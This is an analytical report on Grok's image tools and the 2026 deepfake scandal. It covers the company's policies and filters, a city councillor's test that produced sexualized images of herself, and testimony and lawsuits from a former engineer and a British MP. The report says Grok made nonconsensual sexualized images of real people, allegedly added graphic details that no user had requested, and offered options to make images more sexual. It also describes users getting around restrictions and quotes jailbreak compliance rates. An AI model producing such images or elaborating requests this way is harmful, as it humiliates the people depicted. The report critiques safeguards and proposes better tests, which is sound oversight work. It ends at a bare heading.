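The company's clearest description of its image technology dates from December 2024, when it was still called xAI and released a model named Aurora. *Grok Image Generation Release* (xAI, 2024) describes Aurora as an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network trained on billions of internet examples to predict the next token in a mix of text and images. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or, for images, typically a code for a small patch of the picture. An autoregressive model produces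 tokens in sequence, each based on the ones before it. In a mixture-of-experts network, only part of the network works on each token, which saves computing power.

xAI did not publish the details, but models of this kind generally work as follows. Suppose a user asks for a lighthouse in a storm. Software converts the request to tokens, and the model calculates a probability for every image token that could come first. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until it has enough for a whole picture. A decoder then converts the tokens to pixels. If r is the request and t₁ to tₙ are the image tokens, the probability of a particular picture is

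P(t₁, …, tₙ | r) = P(t₁ | r) × P(t₂ | r, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | r, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Image generation is partly random, so the same request can produce a different picture each time. This is one reason a single demonstration cannot show how often Grok fails.

Many other image programs use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps, refining the whole picture at once. ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Imagine*, a reseller's guide to Grok's current image tool, contrasts the two methods and describes the tool as running on Aurora. A reseller is a weaker source than the company, and the guide gives a release date of December 2024, so it may not apply to the version in use in October 2026.

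To edit a photograph, the model needs both the photograph and the request. In an autoregressive model, software can convert the photograph to tokens and place them before those of the new picture, so that the model can refer to the original as it draws. Developers typically train for this with before-and-after pairs of pictures, so that the model learns to copy whatever the user didn't ask to change. If a user asks for a colleague's blue jacket to be made green, the colleague's face should look almost the same, even though the model has redrawn it.

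A user can also mark the part of the picture to change, called a mask, and the software can leave every pixel outside it unchanged. If the mask covers the jacket, the face can stay exactly as it was in the original. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Grok Imagine Image Quality*, lists both reference images and masks as ways to edit with one of Grok's image models.

Neither method can reveal what the camera did not record, so a model that removes clothing from a photograph generates a fake body based on the pictures it was trained on. But the face is real and friends or colleagues will recognize it, so the image can still humiliate the person.

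Grok's chatbot probably passes image requests to a separate model, and it may refuse or reword a request first. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), an August report on one of its chat models, describes a system that takes in text and images but produces only text. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the previous version as also working mainly in text. Requests made directly in the image tool might skip the chatbot, in which case training it to refuse would not block them. The Grok 4.6 card does not explain how Grok handles image requests.

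### From the first image model to October 2026

Grok's first image feature, which X added in August 2024, used FLUX.1, a model from the German startup Black Forest Labs. According to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s AI Image Generator Will Make Pictures of Almost Anything* (2024), users quickly found that the feature had few safeguards, and they made pictures of Barack Obama using cocaine and of a pregnant Kamala Harris with Donald Trump.

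xAI announced Aurora on December 9, 2024 and said that editing of users' own pictures would follow soon. The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official* (2024) included a comparison, credited to xAI, in which Google's and OpenAI's image generators refused to draw Musk and other generators did not. xAI also promoted Aurora's realistic portraits of famous people, so it seems to have seen a willingness to draw real people as an advantage.

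Grok Imagine, which makes short videos as well as images, followed in August 2025. At first, only subscribers to two paid plans could use it. Its "spicy" setting produced sexualized content and partial nudity, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported widespread concern about combining such a setting with photorealistic people. The problem was therefore foreseeable at least four months before the outcry in January.

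Most of the images behind that outcry were made by editing photographs on X. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by a nonprofit that rates technology for families, traces the @grok account's part in nonconsensual deepfakes to the summer of 2025. On January 2, 2026, Reuters (2026) reported that the account's public media tab was full of pictures that users said Grok had altered for them, and quoted a post by Grok about "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot generated that post without any special information about how xAI's filters work, so the post is poor evidence of what went wrong and should not count as an admission by the company. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

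On January 8, the company limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On January 14, X announced "technological measures" to stop the account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The measures also applied to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That headline is broader than the sentence it is based on, which covers only editing by the Grok account on X. Users of Grok's own app or website could not tell from that sentence what the tool would refuse there.

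xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0, with longer and sharper videos, on February 2, as TechSpot's *xAI launches Grok Imagine 1.0* reported. At the end of July, the company added tools for editing photographs, changing their style and removing backgrounds. Дорошенко's *Grok Imagine навчився переодягати людей та малювати мерч* (roughly, "Grok Imagine has learned to change people's clothes and draw merch") covered that update for a Ukrainian technology site. Changing clothes is an ordinary use of a photo editor, for example to try on a suit, but it is technically close to the use that had caused the scandal.

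On August 7 the company announced *Image 2.0* (2026) for Grok's website and phone apps. Its "magic wand" edits only the area a user points at. The model can work from up to five supplied pictures and placed second, behind OpenAI's, on Arena, a site that ranks AI models, according to The Next Web's *Grok's image tools get a professional upgrade*. By the October hearing, photo editing was one of Grok's main features, and Grok was better at it than in January. It is unclear whether the "spicy" setting still existed under that name.

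### What the written rules cover

Castillo Madrid seems to have left open whether Grok's rules allow sexualized images of real people. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, bars users from undressing real people or altering their images to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". That wording seems broad enough to cover many bikini pictures as well as nudity. Musk announced the name SpaceXSI only in October, so somebody has edited the page since August. But ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same clause on July 12, so the clause was very probably in force at the hearing.

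The company added its clause on undressing fairly recently. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective January 2, 2025, banned pornographic depictions of people, the sexualization of children and violations of privacy, but had no such clause. Under that version, a user who put a real woman in a bikini could have argued that the picture was not pornographic.

Both policies set rules for users, who can lose their accounts for breaking them, but neither commits the company to making Grok refuse prohibited requests. The newer clause appears in a list of ways to violate someone's privacy or right to control the use of their likeness, so a woman who alters her own photograph probably does not break it. To apply the rule correctly, software would have to determine whether the person in the picture had agreed.

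The company's safety framework explains how it manages serious risks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, covered malicious use and loss of control over AI. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which replaced it on June 30, covers four main areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It does not mention sexualized images, even though xAI wrote it after the scandal. The company designed these frameworks around California and European rules on the most severe risks, and other developers' frameworks have similar gaps. But xAI also wrote that it might assess other risks, so it could have included sexualized images.

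### Training data and refusals

A developer can control what an image model learns by filtering its training data. A model trained without images of nudity will usually draw nudity badly. Filtering works less well for sexualized images, because a model trained on images of swimwear and faces can combine them.

In its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on October 27, eleven days after the hearing, SpaceXAI says it takes measures "to limit undesirable training data and outputs", but it does not explain what counts as undesirable or what the measures are. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists web pages and users' interactions among its sources, but Grok 4.5 is a chat model. Stanford CRFM, a university research center that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave xAI a zero in its *xAI Transparency Report* on whether the company identifies the main sources of the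 usage data in its training.

The company may also use uploaded photographs as training data, although users can opt out when logged in. Users who upload a photograph promise that they have the necessary consent from anybody in it. The company relies on that promise, but somebody making a malicious edit would presumably promise this anyway.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company first trained its Grok 4.20 chat model on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, on both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests matter because a model trained only on harmful ones may learn to refuse almost everything.

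xAI wrote that it trained Grok 4.20 to refuse requests "with a clear intent to violate the law". That is a low bar for sexualized images. Putting an adult in a bikini without her consent may be legal in many places, so a model could follow this training perfectly and still make the picture. The usage policy now goes further than the law, and the company would have to train its image model on that stricter rule for refusals to match it. It has not published any account of doing so.

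### Checks on the request and on the picture

An input filter is a separate program that checks a request before the model acts on it. For editing, the filter should check the photograph as well as the words, since "change this to swimwear" is harmless for a shop mannequin but harmful for a schoolgirl. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI lists filters for child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons, and separate protections for cybersecurity. The company says they apply "on some deployment surfaces" but doesn't name which. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include sexualized images of adults.

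A check on the finished picture does not depend on how the request was worded. A classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, can estimate how much skin is visible or whether the person looks like a child, and block the image before anybody sees it. OpenAI described checks on both the request and the picture when it released GPT-4o's built-in image generator in March 2025. SpaceXAI's reference to limiting "undesirable" outputs could include checks on finished pictures. xAI has also said that new safeguards intercept explicit deepfakes made without consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. It did not indicate whether they check the request, the picture or both.

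Using several checks helps most when they fail on different cases. If three checks each miss one prohibited request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one prohibited request in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if the designers of all three allowed swimwear, every bikini picture gets through, and a fourth check with the same definition wouldn't block any of them.

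### Limits, labels and removal

SpaceXAI can restrict who uses a feature. The January 8 limit to paying users made users easier to identify but did not change what Grok would generate for them. X said on January 14 that it would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images are illegal. This leaves the feature in place where the law is weaker. Under the October terms, users must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission until they are 18, and the company promises protections for minors "as required by applicable law". Common Sense Media found in January that teenagers could easily reach Grok's adult features.

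Those terms do not govern Grok on X, which has its own terms of service. The usage policy takes its definitions from the SpaceXAI terms, so its clause on undressing people may not apply on X. X's safety team said in April that X prohibits users from undressing real people with its tools, so the rule may be much the same. But a victim might have to complain under a different document depending on where somebody made the picture.

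Labels help viewers tell that a picture is artificial. A developer can store a record of the image's origin in the file, called provenance metadata, or put a watermark in the picture itself. Metadata is easily lost when people copy or repost an image. SpaceXAI bans users from removing either, which suggests that it uses at least one of them, and its terms allow it to add a notice that AI made or altered the content. It does not specify the technology. A label can protect a politician from a fake scandal, but it does much less for a student whose classmates are sharing a sexualized picture of her that they already know is fake.

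Removal is the last control, and it happens after the harm has begun. Users can report an image through a menu in Grok or by email, and the company says it reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. The usage policy sets no deadline for a response. The person pictured may not use Grok or know that the image exists. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that on January 3, X's safety team emphasized removing illegal content and suspending the users responsible. IBTimes UK relayed a report that sexualized images of famous women later disappeared from Grok's website soon after press inquiries. The company could evidently remove those images quickly once it knew about them, though the women had help from reporters.

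### Why adult settings make this harder

A classifier can enforce a ban on all nudity in an image tool without knowing who is in the picture. If the tool has an adult setting, the classifier does need to know, because a nude picture is acceptable if the woman is imaginary but unacceptable if she is real and has not agreed. A good image model makes the two look alike, so the classifier cannot tell from the picture alone. The developer also cannot remove sexual material from the training data, because the adult setting needs it.

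Recognizing real people is hard to automate. A filter can include a list of celebrities, but nobody has a complete list of private individuals, and building one from their faces would seriously invade their privacy. An uploaded photograph strongly suggests that the person is real, but the software cannot determine whether the uploader is the person shown, a friend with permission or a stranger.

The simplest solution would be to turn off sexualized output whenever a user uploads a photograph of a person. That would block some legitimate work, such as a swimwear company's catalog, and a company that sells a professional photo editor would lose business. A looser filter would also block legitimate work, and it would miss some abuse. If 1,000 of a million edits are abusive, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 950 abusive edits, let 50 through, and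 block 9,990 innocent ones. Users whose innocent edits are blocked will complain, and the company may loosen the filter in response. I still think the strict rule is right for uploaded photographs, because an abusive edit can hurt its victim far more than losing a few minutes hurts a blocked customer.

### Rules, claims and measurements

SpaceXAI's documents contain rules for users, test results, and claims about controls. Of these, only the test results can show how often a safeguard works, and only for the material tested.

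| What the company published | What kind of evidence it is | Does it measure image safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Users may not sexualize images of real people | A rule | No |
| X has measures against editing real people in revealing clothing | A claim about a control | No, it includes no test result |
| Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of harmful requests in a general test | A company measurement | No, the model produces only text |
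| Grok 4.6 complied with 0.00% of requests in a child safety test | A company measurement | No, for the same reason |

SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6's text responses to harmful requests in six languages and used a separate model to judge them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that, in an earlier test, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it did not. The company may have changed the questions between the tests, so the results don't establish that Grok became seven times safer. Compliance with the company's standard set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but compliance on a public test called StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

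A result of zero is also hard to interpret without a sample size. If a model fails none of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. SpaceXAI's card does not include the number of child safety tests.

The company could publish the same kind of results for images. Five weeks before the hearing, OpenAI released a safety report for an image model, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). SpaceXAI does not appear to have published one for Grok Imagine. It has been slow with such reports before. xAI released Grok 4, a major chat model, in July 2025 with no safety report, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's card for that model is dated the following month.

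Outsiders can test Grok's images, but SpaceXAI's usage policy bans adversarial prompting and bypassing safeguards without the company's written consent. A researcher who tests the filters thoroughly without that consent therefore risks losing their account.

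## The sexualized images of Speaker Menin

SpaceXAI has not published tests of its image safeguards, so Menin's experiment was some of the most recent evidence the Council had about them. Her claim that Grok made a sexualized picture of her within seconds is probably true, because SpaceXAI could have used its records to expose a false claim, and no press account reports that Castillo Madrid disputed it. But Menin was presumably not under oath, since she was asking the questions, and the press accounts leave out most of what an engineer would need to work out what happened.

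### What Menin made, and when

Reports differ on the number of images. The Riverdale Press, quoting the Council's news release, mentions one. BKReader first mentions one, then refers to "the images". EFE's story, which Calibre800 reprinted, describes several with Menin's face. ABC Color's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* (2026) is the same EFE story, so it is not a separate source. The difference may be trivial, because many image tools return several pictures for one request.

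It is also unclear whether Menin made the images at the hearing or beforehand. BKReader reported that she demonstrated during the hearing that Grok could generate such a picture. According to the Council's release, she told Castillo Madrid that she had "created" one, which suggests she had already done it. Both accounts could be right if she showed the committee an image she had made earlier. The Council's video of the hearing should show whether she used Grok in the room. SpaceXAI can change its filters at any time, so an image made in September may have passed through different safeguards from one made on October 16.

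None of these accounts describes the pictures beyond calling them sexualized. EFE's reporter grouped them with the "hypersexualized" images of women and children that circulate online, which suggests something more explicit than a picture of someone in a low-cut dress. But the term could cover both a swimsuit picture and a nude, and a filter might block one and allow the other.

The accounts also do not identify any photograph as the source of Menin's face. Her official headshot would have been an obvious choice because it is public and shows her face clearly. Uploading a photograph would have tested Grok's image editing, while typing only her name would have tested its image generation and required Grok to have learned her face from its training data. Editing seems more likely, because an image model is less likely to know a city politician's face than a film star's.

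### Which Grok she used

The accounts do not specify whether Menin used Grok on X or in its own app, or which image model produced the result. X's January measure against bikini pictures of real people covered only the Grok account on X. The measure failed if Menin asked that account for a picture of herself in a bikini and got one, but it did not apply if she used the app or the website.

Molla reported in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis* that a subscriber replied to X's announcement by asking Grok to put the post itself "in a bikini", and Grok posted a picture of a woman wearing one. The picture probably did not break the new rule, because the woman did not appear to be a real person. A different restriction appears to have failed, however. X had just limited image editing through Grok on the network to paying subscribers, but Molla, who did not pay, was able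 to edit the picture to make it "younger".

### The options to go further

Menin said Grok offered options for making the pictures more sexualized. These could have been buttons in the app, a setting, or suggestions the chatbot wrote in reply. If they were buttons that every user sees, a single screenshot would be strong evidence of how SpaceXAI designed the product, and the number of times Menin tried would hardly matter. If the chatbot wrote them, they could vary between conversations, and someone would need to repeat the test to find out how often they appear.

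The wording of the options also matters. An option like "show more skin" would be hard to defend, but "make it bolder" could refer to the colors. EFE did not quote the options, and the Council could settle the question by publishing the text of the options without the pictures.

### The company's reply, and what followed

The Riverdale Press's article, dated a week after Castillo Madrid said the safety team could look into the image, mentions no findings or changes to Grok. SpaceXAI may have investigated privately or sent the Council an answer that neither side has published.

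SpaceXAI probably has records that could fill many of the gaps. If Menin gave the company her account name and the approximate time, its engineers could presumably find the request, the model that handled it and any filter that checked it. They might find that a filter misjudged the picture and needs improvement, that no filter covered the tool she used, or that the filter allowed the picture because company policy permitted that kind of image.

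A fix would be hard to confirm from outside SpaceXAI. If Grok refused Menin's request today, the company might have corrected the general weakness, or it might only have blocked her face or the words she used. Someone would have to test other people's photographs and other wordings to find out which.

### What one success can prove

One image is enough to disprove a claim that Grok never makes sexualized pictures of real people. It also shows that a user could get one quickly, nine months after the company announced its restrictions. Menin is not known as a specialist in attacking AI systems, so her quick success is more worrying than an expert's would be after a day of trying.

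It cannot provide a failure rate, which is the share of prohibited requests that get through. To see why, suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of getting through, and that attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to two imaginary safeguards. The figures are illustrative and are not estimates for Grok.

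| Attempts | Chance of at least one image if the safeguard stops 99% of requests | Chance if it stops 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | about 5% | about 97% |
| 20 | about 18% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | about 63% | over 99.9% |

If Menin tried once and succeeded, that result would be 50 times as likely with the weak safeguard as with the strong one. This would be good evidence that the safeguard was weak, though a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would still run from 2.5% to 100%. If she had been willing to try up to 100 times, getting at least one image would be only about 1.6 times as likely with the weak safeguard, so her success would hardly distinguish the two. The accounts do not include the number of attempts, which limits what anyone can infer from her result.

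If Menin meant "within seconds" to cover the whole time from her first request to the finished picture, she can't have made many attempts. But she might have meant only the time Grok took to answer the request that worked. Members of her staff may also have tried first and told her which wording to use.

Selection bias is another reason not to treat Menin's result as a random sample. If Grok had refused every request, she would have had no image to show and might never have mentioned the test. The public was therefore much more likely to hear about the test if Grok complied than if it refused. This is not a criticism of Menin, since a legislator looking for problems is supposed to report the ones she finds.

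Real attempts are not independent either. If a filter blocks a request because of one word, the same request will probably fail again, but a user who changes the word may succeed every time. A filter that allows all swimwear and blocks all nudity would fail on nearly all requests for bikini pictures and almost none for nudes. Its average failure rate would depend mostly on how many of each the tester tried.

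Even the interpretation most favorable to SpaceXAI is not very reassuring. Suppose that Grok stops 99% of prohibited requests and that Menin needed dozens of attempts. Somebody who wants to humiliate a colleague can also make dozens of attempts, and needs only one to succeed. The chance of that within 100 attempts would be about 63%, unless the company noticed and suspended the account. If users worldwide made 100,000 such requests in a day, again an invented figure, about 1,000 would get through. The number of attempts is still essential for estimating how often the safeguard fails.

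### What a repeatable test would record

The Council could have made the demonstration much stronger with a screen recording and a page of notes. For another tester to repeat it and compare the results, the notes would need to include:

- The date, the time and the tester's location, because filters change and X has said that some of its blocks apply only in certain countries.
- Whether the tester used X, the app or the website, along with the model's name, the type of account and any adult settings.
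- The original photograph, if there was one, and the written consent of the person in it.
- The exact text of every request, including those that Grok refused.
- Every response, including refusals, finished pictures and suggestions for further changes.
- The number of attempts, which the tester should fix in advance so as not to stop at the first success.
- A definition of "sexualized", also fixed in advance, and the ratings of at least two people who apply it separately.
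- The results of the same requests on rival image tools, and of some harmless edits on Grok, to check that a low failure rate does not come from refusing everything.

A modest test might use photographs of five consenting adults, with four requests for each and five repeats of every request, for 100 attempts. If 40 produced sexualized images, the failure rate for those requests would be about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50% if the attempts were independent. The uncertainty would actually be greater because the test used only five people and four requests. It would still be far more useful than one image. Researchers and reporters have run systematic tests with larger samples.

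The Council could give the pictures to an independent examiner instead of publishing them. The examiner could confirm that the pictures fit the definition and that the recording was complete, and Menin would not have to circulate sexualized images of herself to prove her point.

### Menin's consent

Menin consented to her own test, whereas Jess Asato, the British member of parliament who also testified, alleges that Grok generated explicit images of her without her consent. Consent may also affect whether such an image is unlawful. SpaceXAI's rules are mainly about using another person's likeness, so the company could argue that Menin's consensual test did not reproduce the abuse they prohibit.

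That argument works only if Grok had some indication that Menin had consented. If she used an ordinary account and did not say she was the woman in the picture, Grok would have received the same photograph and words from her as from a stranger who wanted to humiliate her. Her consent would then make no difference to what the test shows about the safeguard.

If she asked for a picture of "me" or used an account in her own name, Grok might have treated the request as coming from the person shown. But anyone can type "me", and an account name does not prove that its owner is in the photograph, so a safeguard that relied on either would be easy to bypass. The exact request would show whether she did either.

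Developers can check whether a user is the person in a photograph. OpenAI's Sora video app, released in September 2025, required people to record themselves before it would add them to its videos as a "cameo". SpaceXAI could require a similar recording before Grok makes a revealing edit of anyone's photograph. A stranger with only Menin's headshot would have had much more trouble passing that check than Menin herself.

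## Testimony from a former engineer and a British member of parliament

Menin's image came from a test she set up herself. The Council also heard from Devin Kim, who helped build Grok, and from Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament whom people had targeted using Grok. Both are suing the company, and their court papers are much more detailed than the press reports of their testimony.

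### Kim's work at xAI

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and worked there until September 2025. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed on June 9 in Santa Clara County, California, gives the fullest account of that time. He built Starfleet Academy, a platform for collecting training data and evaluating models, which thousands of workers eventually used. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of the company. He then led the creation of Nebula, which researchers used to inspect models' behavior and compare experiments.

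Kim was therefore well placed to see what data the company collected, including any meant to teach Grok to refuse harmful requests. At his previous employer, Scale AI, he had led a project that produced data for OpenAI to train systems to detect violent or pornographic material. But at xAI he worked mainly on tools and data, so he may have known about Grok's image filters only through colleagues.

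Kang correctly gave Kim's current job as president of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks. The center announced his appointment on June 2 in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) and still called him president in a later notice about another executive.

He sued a week after that announcement. The center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, was also xAI's safety adviser, and Kim says he took several of his concerns to Hendrycks at the time. Hendrycks could confirm parts of Kim's account, but the two men now help run an organization that campaigns on the same subject. Messages they exchanged in 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence than anything Hendrycks says now.

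### Kim's testimony and his complaint

Kim told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5%) worked on AI safety training during his time there, BKReader reported. The figure is hard to interpret without a date, because the company grew so fast that it may not have had 200 technical employees for long. "Safety training" presumably means training models to behave safely, which would exclude engineers who build separate filters and staff who remove posts from X. The figure is better evidence of the company's priorities than of how often Grok failed, because the size of a safety team doesn't determine how well its safeguards work.

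Kim told the Council he had raised concerns that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, according to Kang. These warnings also appear in his lawsuit. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight date them to January and July 2025, and say that in July Kim proposed training Grok to refuse dangerous questions and strengthening its tests for biological risks. Kang's report gives no example of Grok giving anyone usable instructions. SpaceXAI now lists filters for biological and chemical weapons among Grok's safeguards, so it may have adopted some of what he wanted.

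In Kang's translated version of the testimony, Kim said his boss had told him that ensuring AI safety was useless and that AI would kill everyone anyway. The complaint alleges that Ba made these remarks separately, saying "AI will kill us all anyway" around the fall of 2024 and "AI safety is useless" when Kim, Hendrycks and others raised concerns about the model. Kim may have combined them for brevity. If Ba made the second remark to a group, people other than Kim could confirm it.

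Kim's lawyers are much kinder to Musk. They write that he expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. They allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European Union law required, and that Musk had to intervene. Blaming Ba may help the lawsuit, but given Kim's own account, the Council should not assume that Musk shared Ba's views.

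Kang also reports that Kim said the company pressured him to bypass safety features. That would be worse than neglect, but Kang does not identify the features or who pressured Kim.

Kim claimed that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, which is the part of his testimony most relevant to Grok's images. The claim is plausible because xAI released Grok's "spicy" setting while he still worked there. The EFE story that Calibre800 reprinted does not make clear whether Kim meant pictures of real or imaginary people. Many image tools could lawfully offer nude pictures of imaginary adults, but the claim would be far more damaging if the company accepted such pictures of real people without their consent.

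The complaint's opening summary includes neither the "tasteful nudes" claim nor the figure of three in 200. It mentions sexual deepfakes only as something that happened after he left and proved him right. In the section on his warnings, the one most closely related to images dates from December 2024, when he complained, after the release of Grok's image model, that AI safety did not have enough resources or support. The other warnings there concern weapons and political or racial bias. Given these omissions, the Council should ask him for the basis of his claims about nudity, such as a document he read or a meeting he attended. The omissions do not make his testimony false, since a lawsuit about a dismissal can leave out much that would interest a legislature.

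### Kim's dismissal and the state of his case

According to the complaint, Ba fired Kim on September 15, 2025, the week Kim planned to give a presentation to xAI's leadership. Kim alleges that Ba made a series of false accusations in the meeting and then took them back. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes the planned presentation as about safety issues. The complaint describes Kim's work that month as mainly about Grok's discriminatory biases, so the presentation was probably more about bias than bombs or sexualized images.

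The timing supports his claim of retaliation, but Ba may have already decided to fire him for another reason. Kim's main legal claim is under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report, even just to a supervisor, what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. He has to show that his warnings more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired him anyway. Kim can therefore win without proving that Grok was unsafe, and a verdict in his favor would be only weak evidence about its image safeguards.

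He is seeking compensatory and punitive damages and says he forfeited equity when he lost his job, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw. SpaceX's shares began trading three days after he sued, so the equity could be worth a lot. His financial interest is a good reason to look for corroboration, but it doesn't justify dismissing a figure such as three in 200, which the company could easily disprove from its own records if it were wrong.

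xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment in June, and no court had tested the claims, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, which relayed TechCrunch's reporting. The company's only reported response at the October hearing was Castillo Madrid's statement that she did not know about the matter. The case appears to be pending, and press coverage has not mentioned a ruling. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond once they receive a complaint, so the file for case 26CV495445 probably contains an answer or a request to move the dispute to private arbitration. An answer might not add much, because California often allows a defendant to deny an entire complaint in one sentence.

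### The date of Asato's testimony

Asato most likely testified on October 5, at the session SpaceXAI missed, rather than on October 16. The EFE story in Calibre800 lists her among the October 5 witnesses. BKReader does not date her testimony, but it mentions her straight after describing the earlier session and names only Castillo Madrid and Kim when it introduces the testimony of October 16. The NYC Public Advocate (2026), a citywide elected official, published a link to the video of the October 5 session, which would show whether she testified that day.

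If she testified on October 5, SpaceXAI had eleven days to prepare for questions about her images. The press accounts of October 16 do not mention Menin or anyone else asking Castillo Madrid about the images.

### The images of Asato

On January 6, 2026, Asato posted on X that using AI to strip women without their consent was sexual assault. Around January 11, users began asking Grok for similar images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). She posted the next day that she had not consented. One video, based on one of her television interviews, showed a group of men assaulting her. Her court filing alleges that the video included details no user had requested, such as the men pulling up her clothing.

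At least some of the other images seem to have been less extreme. BKReader calls the material "explicit", while the Associated Press story in ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) has "bikini images" in its headline. Asato's account of the harm does not depend on nudity. "It is like somebody has digitally stripped me without my consent," she said in the same story, carried by 560 The Answer under the same title.

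The requests began about three days after the January 8 limit to paying subscribers. That limit did not protect Asato, either because the users had paid or because they used another part of Grok. Images from before January 14, when X introduced a stronger measure, do not show how well that measure worked.

Asato's lawyers partly blame Grok's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for every conversation. They allege that it told Grok there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and to "assume good intent", JURIST reported. If so, Grok may have been following its instructions when it made the images, and the company could not blame users for getting around them. Kim's lawyers similarly argue that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 because of clumsy instructions that xAI had written to counter a supposed bias. However, a system prompt is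 only one kind of safeguard, and the company may have had separate filters that should have caught the images.

### SpaceXSI's defense

In June, Asato sued at the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on July 28 she asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. She also wants damages and the deletion of every copy of the images.

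The company filed a defense dated October 29 under its new name, SpaceXSI. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company's lawyers said it had removed AI-generated images of Asato that broke its terms, including the assault video, but had left others available. This largely confirms the factual basis of her complaint, because the company accepts that such images existed and that some broke its own rules. The report does not date the removals, so they may have come within hours of a complaint or only after she sued.

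SpaceXAI argues that reasonable people would recognize the remaining pictures as fictitious and implausible, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. The argument has some merit, because English privacy law grew out of cases about real information, such as a person's medical treatment, and a fake image of someone's body reveals nothing about their real one. But in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) the Court of Appeal accepted that information can be private even if it is false, and a degrading picture can hurt the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake.

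The argument is also hard to reconcile with the company's usage policy, whose clause against sexualizing real people covers what a picture shows, whether or not it fools anybody. SpaceXAI might reply that the images it left up are not sexual, or that the policy does not cover Grok on X. The Council could ask for a written description of each image and the reason for keeping it, which would reveal more about the company's standards than the policy does.

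On data protection, SpaceXAI says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use somebody's personal data. Asato's lawyers say the company was the controller because it designed, trained and instructed Grok and published the images.

Asato said in November that the company admits it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". If the defense admits this, it is probably the most important evidence about Grok's safeguards in either lawsuit. A filter that checked only the user's words would have missed anything added afterwards, and the company could hardly blame only users. But this is her description of the defense, and the exact wording matters because many image tools automatically expand short requests, which is different from deliberately deciding to add sexual detail.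 English court rules generally let outsiders obtain a copy of a filed defense, so the Council could read it without waiting for the company's cooperation.

The company denies liability and says Asato is not entitled to the order she wants. In late November the case was still at an early stage, and the court had not ruled on liability.

### Records that could confirm or refute their claims

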